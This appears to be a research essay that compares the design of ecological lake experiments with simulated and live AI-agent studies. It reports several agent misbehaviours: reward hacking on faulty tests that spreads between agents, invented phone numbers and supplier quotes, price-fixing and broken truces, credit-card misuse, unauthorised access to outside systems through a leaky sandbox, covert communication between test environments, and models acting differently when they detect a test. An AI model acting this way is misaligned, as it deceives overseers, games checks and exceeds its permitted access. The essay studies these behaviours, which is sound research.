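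Researchers can also test a treatment by giving each lake a different dose and checking whether the response follows the dose. In *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters*, a 2004 reply to a critic, Hurlbert accepted this as a valid test without replicates. He admitted that the abstract of his 1984 paper had wrongly implied that no such test existed.

### Making other explanations unlikely

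The teams that worked on single lakes relied mostly on large treatments kept up for years. The blooms in Lake 227 were so far above the normal level for the area that they are convincing without a t test. But as Schindler himself pointed out in 1987, such "sledgehammer blows" may be a poor guide to how lakes respond to slight, slowly increasing pressures.

A long record from before the treatment makes smaller effects easier to detect, because it shows how much the difference between two lakes normally drifts. If the difference has stayed between −3 and 2 for ten years, a rise to 5 after treatment is unusual. With only one year of earlier measurements, we couldn't tell whether a rise to 5 was unusual.

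Reversing the treatment, as Schindler's team did in Lake 304, makes coincidence even less likely. But a change that the treatment did cause, such as the loss of the shrimp from Lake 223, can remain after the reversal.

Researchers can also test which of several explanations fits the data best. Carpenter and colleagues did this for the east basin of Long Lake, where a curtain had accidentally altered the water. Fertilizer had raised the basin's phosphorus supply about 60-fold, dissolved organic matter had tripled, and the grazers had grown larger. The researchers fitted eight models to seven summers of weekly chlorophyll measurements. The simplest assumed that each week's value depended only on the previous week's value and chance. Five others each added one factor, either the curtain, the reference lake's chlorophyll, the organic matter, the grazers or the phosphorus. The remaining two combined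 the last three factors.

None of these models did significantly better than the simplest one. Phosphorus and organic matter had risen together (correlation 0.64), and the browner water had also changed the grazers, so the data from this basin could not separate their effects. Replicates of the same basin would have had the same problem.

The team then added data from Peter Lake and the west basin of Long Lake, which had clearer water and differed from each other in the size of their grazers. With these data included, the best model combined phosphorus, organic matter and grazers, and let each alter the effect of the others. It made the data over a million times more probable than the simplest model did, and more than 20 times more probable than the second-best model did.

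Carpenter and colleagues concluded that a team with several lakes may learn more by treating them differently than by treating them alike. But they considered replicates essential when effects are subtle and measurements are poor, as in many fishery experiments. Their own result is open to Hurlbert's criticism because its 261 weekly observations come from three lakes. Any other lasting difference between the lakes could account for part of what the model attributes to grazers or brown water.

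### Changes nobody planned

Researchers face the same difficulties, usually with fewer safeguards, when they study a change they did not make. Nobody can ethically cause oil spills in five bays, so researchers have to learn what a large spill does from the ones that happen.

Carpenter's 1990 paper describes an example from air pollution. Around 1960, a new freeway diverted traffic from central Los Angeles, and a new law reduced the most reactive hydrocarbons in gasoline. A later law required changes to new car engines. The statisticians George Box and George Tiao analysed monthly ozone measurements from 1956 to 1972 with a model that allowed for the seasons and for correlation between successive months. Ozone dropped abruptly after the first changes. After the engine law, it declined gradually in summer but not appreciably in winter.

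The analysis showed that chance was an unlikely explanation, but it could not prove that the laws were responsible. The summer decline is more persuasive, because sunlight helps to form ozone and the researchers had expected the engine changes to matter more in summer. The abrupt drop is harder to interpret, because the freeway and the gasoline law came at the same time and there was no comparable city with only one of them.

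### Oksanen against Hurlbert

By 2001 reviewers were rejecting papers for "pseudoreplication", and Lauri Oksanen, an ecologist at Umeå University in Sweden, thought this was doing harm. In *Logic of experiments in ecology* (2001), he argued that the right scale must come before replication, because adding replicates can't distinguish between rival theories that predict the same result at the scale of the experiment.

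He gave the example of an experiment with voles in enclosures, in which adding food and removing predators each increased the population in the short term. These results don't show that both food and predators control vole numbers in the long run. Even if predators alone set the number, extra food will raise it for a while, and if food sets it, removing predators will raise it until the voles run short of food. The experiment correctly measured the effects over the first months, but the dispute was about what happens later.

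Oksanen also defended statistical tests on unreplicated experiments, provided the researchers are honest about what they measure. He wrote the probability of seeing a difference when the treatment has no effect as

p = 1 − (1 − p_v)(1 − p_l)

where p_v is the probability that sampling error and ordinary variation produced it, and p_l is the probability that some local event did. Statistics supply p_v, while p_l has to come from knowledge of the place. If p_v is 0.01 and p_l is 0.10, p is 0.109, nearly all of it from the local event. Taking more samples would hardly reduce it. Oksanen thought ecologists could sometimes agree that p_l is close to zero, but the leaking curtain in Lake 226 suggests that they should be slow to do so.

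His boldest claim was that testing a firm prediction requires no replicates. A theory about all lakes of a certain kind must hold for any one of them, so one treated lake and one reference lake, assigned at random, are normally enough. Other teams can repeat the experiment elsewhere, and a meta-analysis can combine the results.

Hurlbert replied that Oksanen had misunderstood the term. Pseudoreplication is an error in analysing an experiment, so an experiment without replicates involves it only if someone applies the wrong test. He then considered a case in which someone makes a firm prediction but the treatment has no effect. With enough samples, a test will almost certainly find a significant difference between two lakes, and that difference has a 50 percent chance of being in the predicted direction. A correct test at the usual 5 percent level would wrongly support the prediction only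 2.5 percent of the time.

Hurlbert is right about predictions that specify only the direction of a change. A prediction that chlorophyll will rise at least tenfold is much harder to confirm by luck, and Oksanen had limited his claim to effects far larger than the background variation. Hurlbert objected that the limited claim applies to very few experiments and tempts researchers to use stronger treatments than their questions require. He added that anyone who pays for a whole-lake experiment should also measure many things the prediction doesn't cover, and that without replicates the evidence on those would be inconclusive.

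They also disagreed about how to spend research money. Oksanen, like Carpenter, preferred many unreplicated experiments in different regions to a few replicated ones. Hurlbert doubted that meta-analysis could make up for noisy individual results, and said he knew of no meta-analysis in ecology that had provided significant new insights. The number of lakes is not a reason to prefer either approach, because five pairs in five regions use as many lakes as one experiment with five treated and five untreated lakes.

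The scattered pairs would also show whether the effect depends on the region, as the acid experiments in Ontario and Wisconsin did for fish reproduction. Their main weakness is that teams measure different things in different ways, and may never publish a pair in which the treated lake did not respond. A single team with ten lakes would find it much harder to leave out the ones that did not respond.

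## AI agents in simulated worlds and on open platforms: paired cases

An experiment on a single treated lake can't be rerun, and neither can the first month of a real shop run by an AI agent. Researchers can rerun a simulated shop as often as their budget allows. In the last few years they have built both kinds of shop, along with simulated and live versions of a social network and a market.

An agent works in a loop. A program sends a language model its instructions and the recent history, the model replies with an action such as an email or a price change, and the program carries out the action and adds the result to the history. The model can read only a limited amount of text at a time (its context window), so an agent that runs for weeks has to keep notes. A simulation replaces whatever receives the actions, such as the customers, the suppliers and the bank. Researchers could swap the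 simulated surroundings for real ones and change nothing else, but usually the model, the tools or the task changes too, which makes the comparison as confounded as Skelly's comparison of tanks and ponds.

### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives an agent $500 to start a simulated vending business. The agent pays $2 a day for the machine's location, emails wholesalers, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies using information about real suppliers.

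A formula decides how much the customers buy. In simplified form it is

sales = base × (1 + ε (p − p₀) / p₀)

where p is the agent's price, p₀ is a reference price for the product, base is the number sold per day at the reference price, and ε measures how strongly buyers react to price. If ε is −2, a price 25 percent above the reference halves sales. The program then adjusts for the weekday, season, weather and choice of products, and adds random noise. These customers can buy or not buy, but they cannot ask for a discount.

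Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory. A person who tried the simulation once ended with $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, and Sonnet did not increase the value of the business in two of its five runs. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived, announced that the business was closed, and tried to report the $2 fee it was still being charged to the FBI.

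In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic let Andon Labs set up a real version in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment, run by an agent nicknamed Claudius. In Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with Backlund and Petersson, they say they used almost exactly the same code as in Vending-Bench and replaced the simulated parts. The two still differed in several ways:

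| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic employees, who could message the agent |
| Suppliers | Replies written by GPT-4o | Andon Labs, posing as the wholesaler |
| Physical work | A second AI agent | Andon Labs staff |
| Length | Up to 222 simulated days | About a month |
| Runs | Five per model | One |
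| Result | $500 grew to $2,218 on average with the best model | A loss |

Neither version had real suppliers, so the main change was the customers. Petersson recalls that the shop first ran on Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic says it was 3.7. If Anthropic is right, the real shop had the newer model, so its worse result cannot be due to an older model.

Employees began trying to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could message it. They talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It offered employees 25 percent off, although nearly all its customers were employees. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to the discounts but resumed them within days. Its largest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online.

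The discounts could not have appeared in Vending-Bench, because its customers cannot bargain. Backlund and Petersson had expected the agent to use sales figures to choose snacks. Instead, most of the activity came from people ordering odd items over Slack, the office messaging service.

The real shop's loss is weaker evidence about the setting than the kinds of mistakes made there. Sonnet made no gain in two of its five simulated runs, so a loss in one real shop would not be surprising even if real customers were no harder to deal with than the formula.

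One kind of failure did appear in both settings. On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff, much as the simulated agent had tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson's simulation had correctly shown that agents can derail during long runs, but its agents rarely recovered, whereas Claudius returned to normal after noting that it was April Fool's Day.

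### More shops and better models

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts over 500 users and more than $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in. One agent sold $50 credits for $1 during a "Happy Hour", and a customer bought a thousand. The agent also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It later estimated that filling its Happy Hour orders would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue, and cancelled orders after a customer questioned whether the business could afford them.

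People tried to fool the agents several times a day at every site, which customers don't do at most offices. Andon Labs accepts that this may make the test less realistic in exchange for making it harder.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent now had software for tracking customers, could see what it had paid for each item, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, called Seymour Cash, acted as its manager. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after the manager arrived. But the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds.

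Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks helped most and the manager may have done harm. The shop's results are not enough to tell whether this is right, because the models, tools and instructions all changed and there was no unchanged shop for comparison. The employees who were its customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals.

Employees also misled Claudius when it held a vote on a name for the manager. One employee suggested a name, and another convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for it. Claudius then announced that the first employee had been elected chief executive. Both agents were also willing to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Anthropic then lent the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* for further testing. OECD's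 *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, reports losses of over $1,000 from the office and newsroom machines.

In one case, the live shop reproduced a behavior already seen in simulations. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night, drifting from sales targets to "eternal transcendence". Anthropic compares this to an earlier finding about Claude, which Latent Space's hosts describe as coming from a test in which two copies of the model talked to each other. The drift did not depend on customers and required only that two agents talk for long enough.

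*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) quotes Petersson as saying that after a year he did not think people could do much better at running the machine. By then, Andon Labs had opened a store and a café in which agents made the decisions and people did the physical work. It had also tested an agent called Vendo with about 25 *Fortune* journalists, who asked it to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, but it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before. Petersson blamed the number of simultaneous requests. The original Vending-Bench delivers new email once each simulated morning, so it does not test how agents handle simultaneous requests.

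The simulation has changed in response to the shops. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. According to TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 led the rankings in July 2026 with an average of $11,182, about 18 percent of that amount. This seems to conflict with Petersson's remark about the real machine, although he may mean only that a small office shop leaves little room for improvement. The $63,000 is also an estimate, so the models may be trailing a figure that no person has earned.

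In another version, the Arena, several agents run competing machines. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers, joined schemes to fix prices, broke 11 truces with other agents and paid only $8.54 in refunds. The office agents of 2025 had made the opposite mistake and given too much away. But those agents used much older models and had no rival agents to fix prices with, so the difference does not show how real customers affect an agent's behaviour.

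Researchers have also simulated online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket, and *AutoVend* (2026) reviews these simulations. The vending business is unusual in having a simulated and a real version that began with nearly the same code.

### Simulated societies and Moltbook

In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University and Google put 25 agents in a simulated town for two simulated days. The researchers wrote a character for each agent and gave it a memory of what it had seen and done. They told one agent to plan a Valentine's Day party, and by the end about half the agents had heard of it. Later simulations were much larger. OASIS, first described in 2024, can run up to a million agents on imitations of X and Reddit. A group at Tsinghua University reported a simulated society of more than 10,000 agents in 2025.

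Moltbook, a real website modelled on Reddit and open only to AI agents, launched in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topical forums, and people can watch. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) gives later counts from the homepage of 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. By those counts, well over a million registered agents had never written a post, so the number of registrations greatly overstates the size of the active community.

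Unlike the simulated agents, many Moltbook agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools. Their owners choose the model, software and instructions, so the forum contains many different kinds of agent.

It is unclear how much of the activity people steered. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes the site as having no human users in the loop. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) more cautiously says that the site limits direct human participation at the interface and that agents "may operate autonomously", and it warns that the platform's novelty raises questions about validity. Agents post through a programming interface, and linking an agent to a human operator is optional, so a post that an owner dictated can look the same as one the agent composed itself. Without knowing the share of dictated posts, we cannot treat everything on the site as evidence of how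 agents behave.

*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for one month, the largest sample described here. The agents responded strongly to social rewards such as votes, and they settled on and enforced the norms of each forum. This broadly fits the simulations, since agents in OASIS had shown herd behaviour. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) summarizes earlier analyses in which activity and popularity on Moltbook were very uneven, as they are in human online communities. In one analysis, the top tenth of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes, a greater inequality than researchers have measured in human social systems.

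Conversation carried over less well. The agents that *MoltNet* followed kept only loosely to their declared characters, and they rarely talked back and forth or returned one another's emotion. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) considers two explanations. Either the site is mostly a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour, or social behaviour among agents takes forms that look unlike human friendship and conversation.

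The agents in Park's town formed relationships and remembered one another, but the difference from Moltbook may have nothing to do with whether the setting was open or closed. Park's team built a memory and a daily routine into every agent and kept 25 of them together. Moltbook agents vary in how they remember and can leave a thread after one comment. The models, tools and tasks also differ, and the simulated agents were two or three years older. The month of observation on Moltbook also covers the site's opening weeks, when journalists were writing about it and people were joining out of curiosity, so it may be a poor guide to how the forums behaved later.

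### Two markets for agents

*Magentic Marketplace*, which Microsoft researchers released in October 2025, is a simulated market in which some agents act for consumers and others for businesses. The agents carry out whole transactions, from searching and asking questions to negotiating and paying. The consumers and businesses are synthetic, and because the researchers know what each consumer wants, they can calculate how much better off a trade leaves the consumer. They can also test whether a business can manipulate the agents.

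That December, Anthropic tried a market with real people and goods. Its *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents then traded on Slack for a week without consulting them. In the market whose results were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

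Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and told participants only afterwards which one was real. In two copies, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Comparing the same items across copies, Anthropic found that Opus agents sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents on average, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. In one case, the same person's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did.

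The participants did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals almost identically. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a third of the time, so the sample is too small to tell indifference from a modest preference for Opus.

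These four markets had the same people, goods, instructions and tools, so they are good evidence about the models. They are much weaker evidence about how a simulated market differs from a real one, because nothing that happened during the week depended on which copy would count, and the agents negotiated under the same conditions in all four. The experiment was connected to the real world through the interviews at the start and the exchange of goods at the end. At the exchange, one employee discovered that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. A score based on his stated preferences could easily have counted that purchase as a success.

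Microsoft's market has businesses selling to consumers and Anthropic's has colleagues trading belongings, so the two are not a matched pair. The models probably differed too, since Microsoft's paper appeared two months before Anthropic ran its market on what was then its most advanced model. Anthropic also says it did not make its market especially competitive or hostile, so an agent that was easy to manipulate in Microsoft's tests might have done well there.

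### Cheating among 256 agents

Each live case covers one shop or one website. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave up the live setting to control what each agent saw. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and, in part of the work, two open ones, and fixed the design and main measure of every experiment in writing before starting.

Each agent had to write a short program that would pass a set of tests. One test contained a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a particular test and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test. In some conditions, the agent could read a record of its teammates' programs, each marked accepted or rejected.

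The table combines results from several experiments, all with the model gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

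The experiments with planted cheats provide the strongest evidence. Vaid put the same program in the record each time and changed only its label, so the label must account for the difference in results. One added sentence also had a large effect on agents working alone. When they read that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and were not given that sentence.

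Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents to see whether cheating would spread. Each agent saw the previous round's programs from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first of two programming problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12 percent.

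On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the evidence that cheating spreads through networks comes from a single programming problem and a single model.

The comparison of 44 with 2 percent may also overstate how contagious cheating is. Vaid chose where to plant the first cheater, but the later ones arose on their own. An agent that cheats early can lead its neighbour to cheat, see that neighbour's program in the next round, and cheat again out of habit. The count would then wrongly attribute the agent's second cheat to the neighbour. The experiments that planted a cheat in the record avoid this problem.

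The total of 20,111 agents needs similar care, because Vaid counts an agent again in every round. The networks account for 9,167 of that total but had only 2,292 separate agents. Those agents influenced one another, so the independent units for comparing network types are the 12 networks. Cheating reached 34 percent of agents in randomly connected networks and 26 percent in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours. Vaid says the design had little power to detect such a difference.

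Results varied much more between models than between networks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model in the study was more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues, in a study of coding agents, had found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied such cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they do not show whether one company's agents are generally more resistant to copying cheats.

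## Scale, slow processes and missing interactions in agent experiments

David Schindler attributed errors in bottle and tank experiments to their small size, their short duration and the exchanges their walls cut off. The simulated vending business had the last of these problems because its customers could not ask for a discount. Few agent experiments have a live counterpart, so applying the other two explanations to agents relies mostly on analogy. The argument over whether to study AI systems in live settings is older, and it began with a comparison to animals.

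### The case for field study

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed studying AI systems the way biologists study animals. Just as an ecologist can study one species, how its members interact, or how it interacts with its surroundings, researchers could study single machines, groups of machines, or machines mixed with people. At the time, most scientists studying AI systems had built them, and they mainly measured performance on standard benchmark tasks. Rahwan and colleagues saw an urgent need to observe how people and algorithms influence each other in natural settings and over longer periods. Quanta Magazine (2019) compared a researcher who does this to a field biologist watching flocks of birds.

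Their examples were news-ranking algorithms, trading programs and driverless cars, since agents built on large language models came later. Testing machines one at a time may not be enough because, according to *Human-machine social systems* (2024), network effects can produce collective outcomes that do not necessarily follow from individual behaviour. Vaid's coding agents, which picked up cheating from one another, are an example.

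By 2026 the debate had moved on to how to measure what agents can do. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can overstate ability, because a company can train a model on any task precise enough to score automatically. They argue that benchmarks can also understate it, because an agent may fail on something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want researchers also to run "open-world evaluations", in which an agent works on a long real-world task and people read the logs of a few runs closely.

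In the paper's own first test, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, for $25. It then spent about $975 over ten days checking whether Apple had finished its review, and Apple approved the app. People stepped in five times, but four of those were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. The agent also gave Apple an invented phone number, which was visible in the logs but would not have appeared in a pass-or-fail score.

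Kapoor and colleagues concede most of the likely criticisms of such tests. The tests are hard to repeat, and they cannot rank models because two runs of the same model may differ more than runs of two different models. Judging the work takes experts, and nobody can be sure of finding everything in logs that may be hundreds of millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. When people help an agent, it is harder to tell what the agent achieved itself. The internet also changes, so a test repeated a year later would run under different conditions.

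They also accept that one success says little about reliability, since an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on a single attempt. The published app shows that an agent can get through Apple's process, which may be all a regulator or an app store needs to know, but it doesn't show how often agents would succeed. Here the live test shows that an effect can occur, which is the role Srivastava and colleagues gave to microcosms in ecology.

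Cost and the burden on Apple's reviewers are both obstacles to more runs. Building and submitting a hundred apps would cost about $2,500 at the same rate, and Apple's staff would have to review a hundred apps that nobody wanted.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that developers mostly build and test agents in simplified synthetic environments, which leaves a gap between tests and real use. But it describes a remedy within simulation, in which many interacting agents generate an endless supply of new environments. Going by the ecological record, this would add variety and replicates but would not help with anything that all the generated environments leave out.

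METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, supports the argument that closed tests are becoming inadequate. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. Harder closed tasks might fix that, so this is a weaker argument for live tests than the invented phone number, which nobody had thought to test for.

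### Ratios in a population of agents

The Danish tanks behaved like a shallow lake partly because they had a similar ratio of mud to water. By analogy, the number of agents in a simulated world probably matters less than certain ratios.

One of them is the number of agents per person. To reproduce the simultaneous requests that troubled the office agent Vendo, a simulation would have to add customers and also match the number of requests that arrive while the agent is still working on the previous one.

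Another is the number of contacts per agent. Suppose that k other agents see each agent's work, and that each of them picks up a habit from it with probability p. At first, the number of agents with the habit multiplies by

k × p

in every round, so the habit spreads only if k × p is more than 1. With six contacts, as in Vaid's networks, p has to exceed about 17 percent. With 60 contacts, 1.7 percent is enough. An experiment with six contacts per agent could correctly find that a habit dies out and still be wrong about a forum where hundreds of agents read a popular post. Adding more agents with six contacts each would not correct the error.

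The third ratio is the share of agents that run the same model. Agents with the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the average error of n agents varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand agents are worth about three. If the thousand were split evenly among three models whose errors are unrelated, they would be worth about ten. A simulated market in which every agent runs one model may therefore swing more violently than a live market with several. The reverse would hold if a simulation mixed models evenly and one company's model dominated the live market.

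This last ratio can also change overnight, far faster than a gene can spread through a fish population. Rahwan and colleagues pointed out that a change in one driverless car's behaviour could reach millions of others through a software update.

### Processes that take weeks

In the App Store test, the agent lost track of the login details it had received earlier and asked for help. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to memory management during a long task, because after asking, the agent found another way in. The problem probably would not have appeared in a test of an hour or two.

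Habits that spread from agent to agent can take much longer to show. As an illustration, suppose that 1 agent in 10,000 starts adding a hidden fee to its invoices, and that the number doing so doubles every five days:

| Day | Agents with the habit, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 7 | about 3 |
| 14 | about 7 |
| 30 | 64 |
| 49 | about 890 |
| 61 | nearly 5,000 |

Researchers who watched for a week would see three agents, and would reasonably dismiss them as oddities. A test as long as the median tank experiment, 49 days, would end with 9 percent of the agents affected, 12 days before the habit reached half of them. (Growth would really slow a little as fewer agents remained to copy the habit. If the odds of having it doubled every five days instead, half would have it on day 66.)

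The size of the simulated world also changes the timing. A world of 256 agents drawn at random from that population would have only a 2.5 percent chance of including the agent with the habit, so the researchers would have to plant the habit in one of them. At the same rate of doubling, it would reach half of the 256 agents in 35 days. A team that used 35 days as its forecast for the whole platform would be almost four weeks too early, even though it had measured the speed of copying correctly.

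Researchers can shorten the wait by running the simulated clock faster than real time, as a version of Vending-Bench does to cover a year. This works for processes that depend on the number of exchanges between agents. It doesn't make people learn faster, and two of the slow processes that matter most on a live platform depend on people.

Short experiments can miss the effects of reputation. An agent that overcharges a stranger in a one-week market loses nothing if they never trade again, whereas a shop that overcharges its regular customers may lose them over several months. Experiments can also miss how hostile users adapt. Rahwan and colleagues compared the contest between people who attack AI systems and those who defend them to the relation between predators and prey, and warned that studying each machine in isolation would not explain it. Simulated attackers who work from a fixed list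 of tricks do not adapt in this way. The employees who haggled with Anthropic's office shop eventually tired of it, but criminals who make money from an agent have a financial reason to keep trying.

Companies also replace their models on about the same timescale as the habit in the table. METR published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 is dated 1 September, 84 days later, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed 69 days after that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, came out on 22 September. An agent whose owner always used the newest version would have changed models at least twice in five months. Each new model might pick up the habit from the agent's notes or drop it.

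### What a closed world leaves out

A simulated agent world has no real customers, money or law, and usually no agents built and instructed by another company. When a simulated agent fixes prices with a rival, its score goes up, while a real company that did so could face prosecution. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2026) reports, from an inspection of logs, that agents misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks. In real life the cardholder would complain, and the agent's owner would change its instructions or stop using it. A simulation without cardholders leaves out this correction, so it may exaggerate how long the misuse would last.

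Designers can also be wrong about what their experiments exclude. The same inspection found agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing a report by METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that agents in supposedly separate test environments had communicated with one another.

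Anthropic had a similar problem when testing its models' hacking ability. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a Claude model gained access to outside organisations' systems without permission. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was set up wrongly and the model was online. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious.

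The curtain in Lake 226 leaked too, but Schindler's team could still interpret the results because it knew about the leaks. Experimenters who don't check their agents' sandboxes for leaks may unknowingly describe a partly live experiment as a simulation.

### Where agents differ from algae

Researchers can copy a simulated world of agents exactly, which ecologists cannot do with a lake. They can also save the world at any moment, restart it from there many times, and change one thing in half the restarts. This removes most of the difficulty ecologists have with experiments on single lakes, but it does not help if all the copies lack the same thing, such as a customer who haggles.

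A simulation can also contain the same model that companies have deployed, with the same instructions and tools. In a well-matched simulation, any difference from live use must come from the surroundings, from what the agent has stored in its notes, or from chance. Researchers could then add the missing parts one at a time, such as hostile customers and then rival agents, until the simulated results matched the live ones. Ecologists have seldom been able to do this, because a litre of lake water can contain real algae but not a pike or a shoreline.

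Model replacement makes experiments on agents harder because, unlike the fish in a lake, an agent can change into a different kind of subject halfway through a study. In a simulation, researchers can keep using the old version of a model for as long as the company offers it. On a live platform, each owner decides when to change models, so a three-month study may begin with one mixture of models and end with another.

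### Tests that a model recognises

Unlike algae, which grow the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them, a language model may respond differently if something in its instructions looks like a test. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes measurements of this from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests. Investigators examined the model's internal activity in automated safety tests and scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that signs of treating the situation as a test were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Of the transcripts, 43 percent scored 6 or more, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models.

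According to the post, the card gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour. A small experiment suggests the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards, took the shortcut 34 percent of the time. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut this to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, chosen because it had shown the most telling change in earlier work, so the drop is probably larger than average.

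A little algebra shows what a researcher would have to measure. Suppose a model breaks the rules at a rate U when it treats a situation as real and at a rate A when it treats it as a test. Let T be the share of test runs that it treats as tests, and L the share of live runs that it wrongly treats as tests. Then

live rate − test rate = (T − L) × (U − A)

If U is 30 percent, A is 10 percent, T is 50 percent and L is 10 percent, the test rate is 20 percent and the live rate is 28 percent. Running the test a thousand times would make the 20 percent estimate very precise but would not close the gap. The 43 percent in the system card is some guide to T, but the gap also depends on U, A and L.

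*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable live use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a false one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions.

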